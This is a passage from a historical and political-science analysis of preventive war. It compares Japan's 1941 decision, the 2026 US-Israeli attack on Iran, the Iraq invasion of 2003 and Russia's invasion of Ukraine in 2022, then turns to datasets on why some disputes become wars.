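| Year of war | New supply (million kl) | Consumption (million kl) | Stock at year's end (million kl) |
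|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 5.2 | 4.05 |
| Second | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.65 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.75 | 2.2 |

Suzuki wanted to keep 1.5 million kilolitres in reserve, so at the end of the second year Japan would have only about eleven days' oil to spare. He also assumed that Japan would lose no more than a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but in 1944 it lost well over three million.

An army colonel who had returned from Washington in August reported that the United States produced twenty times as much steel as Japan and more than a hundred times as much oil. Japan's naval planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941, and expected the ratio to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

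The government had also heard a forecast of defeat. In the summer of 1941 young officials and officers at its Total War Research Institute acted as a cabinet in a simulated war. They concluded that Japan would win at first, then lose a long war that the Soviet Union would eventually join. Tojo heard their report and replied that real wars do not follow such exercises, since few people in 1904 had expected Japan to beat Russia.

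### Why leaders who expected to lose chose war

Sagan (1988), in *The Origins of the Pacific War*, found that Japan's decision to go to war followed "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". He rejected the common view that it was a kind of national suicide. A leader can think defeat likely and still prefer to fight. Suppose he rates total defeat at 0, giving up the past decade's conquests at 20, and a negotiated peace that keeps them at 100. He will choose war if he thinks it has more than a one-in-five chance of producing that peace.

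Japan's leaders hoped to get such a peace by seizing the oil and a ring of island bases, then waiting until Germany had beaten Britain and the Americans had tired of fighting. On 1 November the finance minister, Kaya Okinori, doubted that the United States would attack if Japan did nothing. Nagano answered that the enemy would be much stronger in three years. When Kaya asked when Japan could fight and win, Nagano said now. Tojo feared that if Japan waited, it would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years.

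The rivalry between the army and the navy made it harder to choose peace. Several senior naval officers privately doubted that they could win a long war, but the navy had justified its budget for decades by preparing to fight the United States. In October the navy minister would not say openly that the navy could not fight the United States, and left the decision to Konoe. If he had said so, the army would have found it much harder to insist on war.

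In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland (2015) argues that a state that depends on trade becomes dangerous when it expects to lose it. On his account, Japan's leaders would have kept the peace if they had been confident of future supplies. He thinks Roosevelt became less willing to compromise with Japan because he wanted to keep it from attacking the Soviet Union, which was barely holding out against Germany.

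Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) puts more weight on Japanese politics. In his account, the army and navy each wanted their own expansion, and their compromises committed Japan to more expansion than it could sustain. This is a serious objection to treating the war as simply preventive. Japan needed so much foreign oil partly because it was fighting in China, and it could have regained access to American oil by leaving. The fear of decline explains well why Japan attacked in December 1941, but it does not explain why the army refused to give up China.

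### A truce, but no lasting bargain

The two sides came closest to a deal in late November. Japan offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil and stopped helping China. Hull drafted a three-month truce in reply. Under it, Japan would leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 troops in the north, and the United States would sell it some oil for civilian use.

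Hull never sent this draft. Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek protested, Churchill worried about its effect on China, and reports arrived of Japanese troopships heading south. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hull knew that Tokyo had set a deadline and regarded its offer as an ultimatum. On 26 November he delivered a different note, calling on Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China. Japan's carriers were already leaving for Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. An imperial conference approved war on 1 December, and the carriers attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

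Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that the United States had nearly stopped Japan's southward expansion by diplomacy when it made the liberation of China a condition of peace. The drafts partly support him, because in both Japan would leave southern Indochina in return for oil. But they differed on how much oil, and Hull's proposed truce would not have ended American aid to China.

A longer agreement would have needed promises that neither side could trust. The United States could have cut off the oil again once its new ships were ready. Japan could have stored the oil and attacked later, and it had already moved into southern Indochina during talks. A large advance delivery of oil would have made Japan less reliant on American promises, but would also have fuelled the fleet the Americans feared.

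Even so, a three-month truce might have prevented this war. Japan's plan depended on German victories, and on 5 December the Soviet army began the counter-offensive that drove the Germans back from Moscow. By March 1942 Japan's leaders would have had much less reason to rely on Germany, though they would also have had less oil.

### Iran's nuclear programme before the attack

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Critics objected that some of the main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years and that the deal did not cover missiles. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

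New talks in 2025 ended in war. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

Afterwards, Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites but not those the Americans had bombed. It wanted agreed rules for inspecting facilities that another state had attacked. By February 2026 the IAEA could not verify whether enrichment had stopped or confirm the state of the uranium stock, though it had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran could probably have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in about a week. Making a usable weapon would have taken months longer, perhaps a year. The strikes probably lengthened that time but also made it much harder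 for outsiders to estimate.

American intelligence did not support the most urgent public warnings. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could not have missiles able to reach the United States until 2035. Neither assessment rules out a threat that developed more slowly, and Iran's shorter-range missiles could already hit Israel and American bases in the region.

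Oman mediated three rounds of indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in February 2026, while the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. The last round took place in Geneva on 26 February, and Trump gave the order to attack the next day.

### The reasons the attackers gave

In an address that CTV News published in full, Trump said on the night of the attack that the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". He accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme and of developing missiles that could soon reach America. He promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, and told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended.

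Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason. AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026) reported him saying that the United States knew Israel was about to strike and that Iran would retaliate against American forces. He said Iranian field commanders had orders to respond automatically. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) noted that no Trump official had previously been so explicit about Israel's part in starting the war. Trump contradicted Rubio. He said that he might have forced Israel's hand and that, in his opinion, Iran was going to attack first.

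Rubio's argument, which Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* calls "double preemption", can explain the timing of the American attack. It does not show that Iran was planning to start a war, because the expected Iranian attack would have been a response to an Israeli one. It also assumes that the United States could not have persuaded Israel to wait.

Israel's government claimed that Iran was preparing a large-scale attack, but this remains unverified. The senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran planned a first strike on the United States, and Iran denied intending one.

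The State Department's legal adviser made a third argument on 21 April, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He said the United States was defending itself and Israel in a conflict that had never ended, so it did not need to show that an attack was imminent. A critique in Just Security replied that force is lawful in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives are unavailable or exhausted.

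### The case that the war was preventive

Rubio also made an argument similar to Nagano's. In a clip on PolitiQuote's *Marco Rubio* page, he said that Iran was the weakest it had ever been, but that in a year or a year and a half nobody would be able to touch it. JNS's *Rubio rejects claims Trump acted against Iran for Israel’s benefit* reports that he expected Iran to build enough missiles and drones to overwhelm any defence, and then to move towards a nuclear weapon behind that shield.

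Israel said the deadline was sooner. In a statement published by PBS, Netanyahu said that Iran was burying its nuclear and missile programmes where Israel could not reach them, and that its negotiators were stalling. His office's spokeswoman told reporters that new bunkers would have made both programmes "immune within months", JNS reported.

These statements describe a preventive war almost exactly, but officials made them after the attack, when they had reason to defend it. The American and Israeli deadlines also differ, by as much as a year or more. Without the intelligence behind them, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments made different forecasts about the same bunkers and missiles or only gave different figures in public.

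### The case for other aims

The main alternative explanation is that the attackers wanted to bring down Iran's government. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump had said two weeks earlier that regime change would be the best thing that could happen. *Israel's 'Roaring Lion'*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, identified a military aim of weakening Iran's forces and a political aim of putting pressure on its leadership. By 30 March, Rubio's list of objectives covered the air force, the navy, missile launchers and weapons factories, but not regime change (Small Wars Journal, *Rubio on Objectives in Iran*, 2026).

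The two explanations are compatible. If the attackers believed that no promise from Iran's government could last, replacing that government was one way to solve the problem. But the timing also fits opportunism. Iran's security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, its currency had collapsed, and its regional allies had weakened. An attacker that had long wanted to overthrow Iran's rulers might have attacked then even if Iran had not been building bunkers.

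Misjudgement probably mattered too. According to press accounts, Netanyahu told Trump on 11 February that victory was nearly certain, that bombing could help bring down Iran's government and that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Some of Trump's officials were sceptical. Iran closed the strait to most shipping within days of the attack, and its government survived.

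Critics have also suggested domestic political motives, pointing to Netanyahu's corruption trial and Trump's falling popularity. Both leaders may have hoped to benefit, but there is little evidence that this influenced the decision to attack.

### The dispute over a deal

According to Reuters, Iran called the attack unprovoked and pointed out that it came during negotiations. Iran has long denied seeking a nuclear weapon and claims a right to enrich uranium for civilian use.

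The best evidence that a deal was available is the account of the mediator, Oman's foreign minister Badr Albusaidi. He said on 27 February that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full verification. According to Khaleej Times' *Iran agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium, Oman mediator says* (2026), Iran would also have diluted its existing stock and turned it irreversibly into fuel. Albusaidi thought the parties could settle every remaining issue within three months. Without a stock, Iran would have needed much longer to make a bomb, and inspectors would have had more time to detect the attempt.

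Nate Swanson, a former State Department official who worked on the 2025 talks, disagreed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the talks were not a feint but that a deal was "never close to coming together". In his view, Iran expected to bargain within the framework of the 2015 agreement, while Trump wanted a different and better deal to justify having left that agreement. He added that Khamenei had become more obstinate after the strikes of June 2025.

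The negotiators' accounts also conflict. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran rejected a ban on enrichment and boasted of having enough uranium for eleven bombs. Diplomats with knowledge of the talks said he had misrepresented the exchange, and that Iran had offered to suspend enrichment for several years. Witkoff had reason to play down progress in the talks because his president had just started a war, while a mediator who wanted to prevent it had reason to exaggerate that progress.

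Albusaidi's terms, if he reported them accurately, met much of the nuclear demand, and talks were due to resume on 2 March, so a nuclear deal may well have been possible. But the terms did not cover Iran's missiles, and the missile shield was central to the argument for a preventive attack. It is much less certain that Israel would have accepted the deal, or that the United States would have restrained Israel.

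### The war so far

By 17 April at least 3,000 people had died in Iran and over 2,100 in Lebanon, while Israel had lost 23 people and the American armed forces 13, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *The Latest*. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, but WTOP News' *The Latest* (2026) described it as faltering almost immediately because the parties disagreed about whether it covered Lebanon. Talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

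In late May negotiators tentatively agreed to extend the truce by 60 days and open nuclear talks, though The Irish Times' *JD Vance confirms tentative US-Iran deal* (2026) reported that the vice-president did not know whether Trump would sign. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June. They soon attacked each other again, then agreed to stop in the last days of June, according to Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait.

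At the start of December, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), which reposts CBS reporting. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the American military had counted 163 merchant ships turned back, and that Iran claimed several tankers had hit mines that week.

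The war has badly damaged Iran's armed forces but has not resolved the dispute over enriched uranium. Trump said in April that he did not care about the uranium because it was deep underground, which seems to conflict with his original case for war. If the uranium is still usable, Iran now has a stronger reason to make a bomb from it.

### How the two cases compare

Japan was falling behind the United States in almost everything that matters in a long war. The United States and Israel were not in decline in that sense, but they said they were losing the ability to destroy particular weapons with acceptable losses. The standard indicators of national power would not measure this kind of decline.

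The evidence about speed is also much better for Japan. Its planners expected oil to run short within one or two years and their relative naval strength to fall by more than half within three. They recorded these forecasts in secret before deciding on war. For 2026 there are only public claims, which range from a few months to a year and a half. Historians may find that officials believed these figures, or that they chose them after deciding to attack.

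In both cases, the stronger side had some control over the shift in power. The United States could have slowed Japan's decline by selling it oil. In 2026 the attackers, who had already bombed Iran once, could have threatened to bomb any new bunkers as they appeared. The threat would have worked only if they could detect the construction in time, and they had lost many of the inspections that would have helped because of the 2025 strikes.

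Japan did not trust the United States to keep supplying it with oil, and the Americans doubted that Japan would stop expanding. In 2026 the attackers doubted that Iran would refrain from building a bomb once its missiles protected it. Iran also had reason to distrust them, because Trump had abandoned one agreement while Iran was complying with it, and Israel had attacked during the talks of 2025. Diluting the uranium would have been a concession Iran could not quickly reverse, whereas the United States could have restored sanctions or sent its bombers back at any time.

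## Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons that, as it turned out, Iraq no longer had. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 expecting to control the country within days or weeks. Both attackers had access to evidence that should have made them less confident.

### Why Saddam stayed ambiguous

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, with sanctions to stay in place until it did. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, American-led investigators under Charles Duelfer found that little of Iraq's weapons capability had survived 1991. Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended, but he had no written plan.

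Duelfer's investigators concluded that Saddam left his enemies unsure about his weapons mainly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980–88, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. He worried that inspectors would show Iran how weak he had become. *Regime Strategic Intent* says he needed to convince the UN that he had disarmed and Iran that he might not have, and that he never resolved the contradiction. According to RFE/RL, even many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

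Much of this account comes from prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to blame Saddam. One said that Saddam never spoke of deception as a policy. In December 2002 Iraq formally declared that it had no banned weapons, which would be odd if Saddam wanted others to believe it had them.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a less deliberate process. Iraq had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s, and afterwards both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions less likely. In a seminar on Iraqi and UN records, Braut-Hegghammer said that by 2002 any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war. The regime also had far more trouble making its own officials cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. On this view, some of what looked like concealment resulted from fear and disorder.

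Saddam also misread the United States. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that it would not invade, because it already had military bases in the region and feared casualties. He expected any attack to resemble the four-day bombing campaign of 1998. The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* suggests that he also thought his army could stop an invasion far from Baghdad while France or Russia arranged a ceasefire. His vice-president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, saw a disastrous war coming but admitted that he had not tried very hard to say so. The American army gathering in Kuwait was an expensive signal of resolve, but Saddam still did not believe it.

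### What the inspectors had found

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned that month after four years away. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before the war. They found some empty chemical warheads and established that one type of missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March 2003.

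Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council on 7 March that Iraq's cooperation had improved. He expected the remaining tasks to take months. On the same day Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said he had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He added that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

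The inspectors had not shown that Iraq was free of banned weapons. Iraq still could not account for chemical and biological material that it claimed to have destroyed years before, and no search of a large country can prove that nothing is hidden there. But inspections can make new weapons harder to build even when they cannot establish whether old stocks remain. A government hiding uranium enrichment from inspectors has to avoid the most convenient sites, which makes the work slower and more expensive. The inspections of early 2003 were therefore more useful for guarding against a future Iraqi nuclear bomb, the greatest danger, than for finding a few old shells.

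### How the assessments hardened

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear part. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

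The commission traced the error to analysts' assumption that Iraq, which had hidden weapons before, was hiding them again. The assumption had once been reasonable, but analysts accepted evidence that fitted it and explained away evidence that did not. The claim about biological weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories. The president's daily briefings were more alarming than the joint estimate and less careful about doubts. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians used them.

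British assessments hardened in a similar way. Sir John Chilcot, who led the official inquiry into Britain's part in the war, described an "ingrained belief" among policymakers and intelligence officers that Iraq had kept some weapons and could hide them from inspectors (*Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, 2016). When Prime Minister Tony Blair presented the case to Parliament in September 2002, he expressed a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had judged that Iraq could not develop a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

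Officials then used these assessments to judge Iraq's denials and the inspectors' reports, which made the belief very hard to correct. To someone sure that the weapons exist, an empty warehouse looks like proof that someone moved them. On 17 March, ten days after Blix and ElBaradei had reported, the committee's chairman still told Blair that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### Troops and deadlines

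President Bush decided in December, within weeks of the inspectors' return, that inspections would not achieve what he wanted and that the United States would attack early in 2003. At the end of January, Blair accepted an American timetable for war by mid-March. Sir Christopher Meyer, then the British ambassador in Washington, told the Chilcot inquiry that planners had set the military timetable before the inspectors started work.

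The deployment of troops helped to create an alternative to war, since Iraq would probably not have readmitted inspectors without a threat of invasion. But it also put pressure on the United States to invade. Keeping a large army in the desert for months was expensive, commanders wanted to fight before the summer heat, and withdrawing would have embarrassed Bush and weakened later threats. These pressures were mild compared with those on Germany in 1914. The United States would have defeated Iraq just as surely in the autumn, while Germany stood to lose its only plan for winning if it waited.

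Britain wanted a second UN resolution that would declare Iraq in breach of its obligations. By 12 March it was clear that most of the Security Council would not support one before the Americans attacked. The United States then gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options and that force "was not a last resort". He found that Saddam posed no imminent threat and that containment could have continued for some time. He accepted that military action might have become necessary later, and he took no view on whether the invasion was legal. His verdict applies to Britain's decision, but the United States faced the same facts. One possible settlement would have left Saddam in power under close and lasting inspection. Inspectors were already in Iraq, and most of the Security Council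 supported this approach. Few wars seem more avoidable, provided that Washington mainly wanted to disarm Iraq.

### A preventive war against an uncertain threat

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) explain the war with their theory that a state may attack when it cannot rule out that a rival is secretly arming. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less confident of detecting a threat in time and more afraid of missing one. A nuclear Iraq would have been almost impossible to attack, while a non-nuclear Iraq looked beatable with little loss. North Korea was closer to a bomb, but a war there would have been far more destructive because its artillery could devastate South Korea.

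Suppose, using invented figures, that a government puts the damage from an undetected Iraqi bomb at 1,000 and the damage from a preventive war at 50. War looks worthwhile if the chance of such a bomb is above 5 per cent. If a terrorist attack leads the government to raise its estimate of the bomb's damage to 5,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. This resembles the "one per cent doctrine" attributed to Vice-President Dick Cheney, under which the United States had to treat unlikely catastrophes as if they were certain. But if the war will actually do 500 in damage, the threshold then rises to 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to war is doing nothing. If inspectors can remove most of the danger, war is worthwhile only if removing the small remainder justifies the damage from the war.

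Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, accepts that Iraq could not make a believable promise to stay disarmed, but thinks the theory leaves out too much. Bush and his advisers believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam was trying to send different messages to different audiences. Both governments were ignorant largely because they deceived themselves. Lake also points out that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after conquering it. By Chilcot's count, at least 150,000 Iraqis had died by July 2009 from the invasion and the instability that followed.

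In a direct reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake questioned whether uncertainty had caused the war. He argued that nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons, and that a government that is certain, even wrongly, does not attack because of doubt. Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials were not sure whether Iraq was arming. They agreed that misperception and multiple audiences belonged in a full history of the war, but denied that either was necessary for the war to happen.

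Their account explains well why the war came after 2001 and why it was against Iraq, but it explains the last few months before the invasion less well. If uncertainty about a nuclear programme was driving the decision to invade, ElBaradei's findings should have affected it, and there is little sign that they did.

Butt (2019) rejects the preventive account. He argues that although weapons were the main public justification for the war, this does not prove that they mattered to the people who decided on it. In his view, the United States wanted to restore its reputation for unassailable power after 11 September, and it chose Iraq because Iraq was weak and unpopular. If he is right, no weapons inspection could have satisfied the US government.

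Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, places Butt in a "hegemony school" and contrasts it with a "security school" that largely accepts officials' claims that they feared terrorism and weapons. The security school relies on the word of officials who have an obvious interest in claiming that they wanted to avoid war. The hegemony school emphasizes a wish for American dominance, which had existed for years and so cannot explain why the invasion came only in 2003. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may better explain the choice of Iraq as the target, and the security school the timing of the war. The dispute may last, because scholars have seen only a fraction of the documents.

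### Russia's draft treaties

Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed an armed separatist movement in the eastern region of Donbas. In 2021 it twice massed troops near Ukraine's borders. On 17 December it published two draft treaties, one with the United States and one with NATO. The treaties would have barred Ukraine and other former Soviet states from joining NATO. Countries that were already members in May 1997, before Poland and other former Soviet allies joined, would also have had to withdraw any forces they had stationed in eastern Europe since then.

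The United States and NATO replied in writing on 26 January 2022. They refused to rule out new members but offered talks on missiles and military exercises. The United States was willing to discuss mutual limits on ground-launched missiles and combat troops in Ukraine, and to let Russia check that American launch sites in Romania and Poland held no cruise missiles. Russia responded that these replies ignored its main demands.

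Because Russia published such sweeping terms and left itself little room to retreat, some Western officials thought it wanted a refusal. But the drafts may have been an opening bid. According to The Wall Street Journal, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 19 February that Ukraine give up its hope of joining NATO as part of a wider European security agreement. Zelensky answered that nobody could trust Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, to keep such an agreement. His objection was strong because Russia had already promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory.

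### What the American warnings achieved

American intelligence agencies had learned of Russia's plans by the autumn of 2021. In early November William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow to tell Putin that the United States knew what he was preparing and would respond severely. Burns left thinking that Putin had almost made up his mind to invade.

The United States then released its intelligence with unusual speed. In early December officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January and February the American and British governments publicized alleged Russian plans to stage a fake Ukrainian attack and to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv. Russia continued to deny that it planned to invade until it did so on 24 February.

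The disclosures made Russia's pretexts less believable and gave allies time to prepare sanctions. But many governments were slow to accept them, partly because they remembered the American claims about Iraq. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and therefore thought Russia would choose another option. The French were right about the cost, but Putin did not share their estimate.

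A warning takes away an attacker's advantage of surprise only if the defender acts on it. In late January, Zelensky complained that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy. Ukraine also had military reasons for caution. It did not know where the main attack would fall or how much help it would receive, and mobilising early might have given Russia an excuse to attack. It kept most of its best troops near Donbas. Researchers at RUSI later estimated that Russian forces north of Kyiv at first outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

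Disclosing Putin's plans could do little to change his mind, because he already knew them. He needed to learn that the invasion would fail, but the people warning him did not believe it would. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in March that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Biden had also said in December that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not an option, so Putin had only sanctions and arms deliveries to fear. The sanctions of 2014 had been mild, and Russia had since built up large financial reserves.

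### How Russia came to expect a quick victory

The RUSI researchers reported that Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in about ten days and to be ready to annex it by August. Russia's early moves fit this plan. Airborne troops tried to seize an airport just outside Kyiv on the first morning, and riot police travelled with some of the leading columns. On 26 February, a Russian state news agency published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then quickly removed it.

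Putin had some grounds for optimism. Russia had taken Crimea almost without a shot, its intervention in Syria had succeeded, and Zelensky was unpopular. The FSB, Russia's security service, was responsible for judging the political mood in Ukraine and had cultivated a network of collaborators there. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB told the Kremlin Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops, even though polls it had commissioned showed that many would resist.

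Secrecy removed other chances to correct the mistake. Many Russian officers learned that they were going to war only days or hours before it began, too late for people who understood the practical difficulties to object. At a televised meeting on 21 February, Putin humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service for hesitating over a question about Donbas, so officials who watched had little reason to bring him bad news.

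### Explanations of Russia's decision

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer blames NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine. The alliance declared in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, although Burns, then the ambassador in Moscow, had warned that Russia's elite regarded Ukrainian membership as the brightest of all red lines. Russia also objected to NATO's expansion in the draft treaties. But Ukraine was nowhere near joining in 2022, and Russia reacted fairly calmly when Finland, with which it shares a long border, joined in 2023. Mearsheimer answers that Ukraine matters much more to Russia than Finland does, and that Western arms and training were already making Ukraine a member in all but name.

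Others, such as the historian Jeffrey Mankoff, stress Putin's imperial view of Ukraine. In an essay of July 2021, Putin claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that modern Ukraine was a Soviet creation. In June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who in his telling had taken back Russian land. Reuters reported that Putin's envoy, Dmitry Kozak, had reached a provisional agreement with Kyiv to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it as insufficient. The Kremlin denied the story. If the story is true, it seriously weakens the claim that NATO was Putin's main concern.

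A third explanation is fear of Ukraine's growing strength. The military analyst Rob Lee argued in January 2022 that Moscow thought waiting would be worse than acting. Ukraine was developing missiles and had used a Turkish armed drone in Donbas for the first time in October 2021. Its government had also moved against Putin's closest ally in Ukrainian politics. In his speech on the morning of the invasion, Putin said the danger was growing every year and recalled the Soviet Union's failure to prepare for Germany's attack in 1941. Russia expected to defeat Ukraine in ten days, which is consistent with this fear, because a preventive war makes sense only while the opponent is still weak. But the speech doesn't show that fear was Putin's motive, because a leader who simply wanted Ukraine's land would have given the same one.

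Adam Casey and Seva Gunitsky argued shortly before the 2022 invasion that Putin had become dangerously cut off from accurate information. He had spent much of the pandemic in isolation and relied on a few like-minded advisers. Poor information explains why he expected an easy victory better than why he wanted one, so it supplements the other explanations.

Peace talks after the invasion provide a partial test. In March and April 2022, after Russia's attack on Kyiv had failed, Russia and Ukraine drafted a treaty under which Ukraine would be neutral and other countries would guarantee its security. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who studied the drafts, found that Russia wanted a veto over any help from the guarantors and a limit of 85,000 troops on Ukraine's army, while Ukraine proposed a limit of 250,000. Neutrality clearly mattered to Russia, but Russia's terms would have left Ukraine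 unable to resist a second invasion.

### Hidden weakness and unseen strength

The United States overestimated Iraq's strength, and Russia underestimated Ukraine's. In the usual bargaining models, a state gets better terms by hiding weakness, and Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons may have helped it in this way against Iran. The ambiguity had the opposite effect on the United States, which expected to win easily in 2003 and feared the weapons Iraq might have later.

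Iraq could reveal its weakness through inspections, and by March 2003 it was largely doing so. But Iran would see the same reports. An outside guarantee against Iranian attack might have made this less dangerous for Iraq, but it is hard to imagine the United States offering one to Saddam.

Ukraine had no comparable way to reveal its strength. Revealing its defensive plans would have helped Russia attack, and much of its strength depended on how its people and president would behave once the invasion began, which even its friends could not predict. A better army near Kyiv or a Western promise to fight might have deterred Putin, but accurate intelligence about his plans could not replace either.

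## Wars compared with crises that were settled

Before each of the wars described so far, leaders misread their opponents, feared a stronger enemy or doubted its promises. Leaders often do the same in crises that end peacefully. A researcher who studies only wars therefore cannot tell whether these things make war more likely or are simply common in disputes between states.

To find out whether war is more likely when one side fears decline, researchers have to compare wars with crises that were settled. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 crises produce 10 wars, and that one side feared decline in 8 of those 10. If one side also feared decline in 72 of the 90 peaceful crises, war followed 10 per cent of the time with or without the fear. If one side feared decline in only 18 of the 90, the risk of war was about 31 per cent with the fear and 3 per cent without it.

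### What the datasets count

Most statistical work on this question uses data from the Correlates of War Project, which counts sustained combat between states as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle. The project's much broader list of disputes, *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. It defines a dispute as a connected set of incidents, short of war, in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses force against another. If the fighting grows enough, the project records that the dispute reached the level of war. Several smaller clashes can together reach that level.

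Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counts 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and about 2,300 militarised disputes over roughly the same period. About 3% of disputes therefore became wars. This percentage is rough because other scholars' lists include more wars.

Many of the disputes never came near war. The University of Alabama lists cases that were included in the data only because a government protested about another state's treatment of private citizens, with no military action between the two states. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changed more than 72 per cent of the original data and proposed removing 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total. Removing them would raise the share that became wars only to about 4 per cent. The removals matter more for comparing wars with settled crises, because a quarrel over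 an arrested fishing crew helps little in explaining how the Cuban missile crisis stayed peaceful.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program uses a lower threshold. It records an armed conflict when fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, and a war when it causes at least 1,000. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the number of interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports four for 2024.

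OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the eight conflicts. Russia fought Ukraine; Israel fought Iran, Syria and Yemen; Pakistan fought India and Afghanistan; Thailand fought Cambodia; and the United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthis. These figures show that states are fighting each other more often, but not whether a larger share of disputes is turning violent, because they leave out disputes that ended with fewer than 25 deaths.

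### Territory, alliances and arms races

Senese and Vasquez (2005), in *Assessing the Steps to War*, compared disputes that became wars with disputes that did not. They asked whether the two states were quarrelling over territory, had relevant allies or were building up arms against each other, and how often they had clashed before. Their later book, *The Steps to War*, covers disputes from 1816 to 2001 and finds that war becomes significantly more likely as these conditions combine.

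Territorial disputes were especially likely to lead to war between states that did not share a border. This suggests that disputes over land are dangerous in themselves, and not only because they often arise between neighbours, who can easily reach each other.

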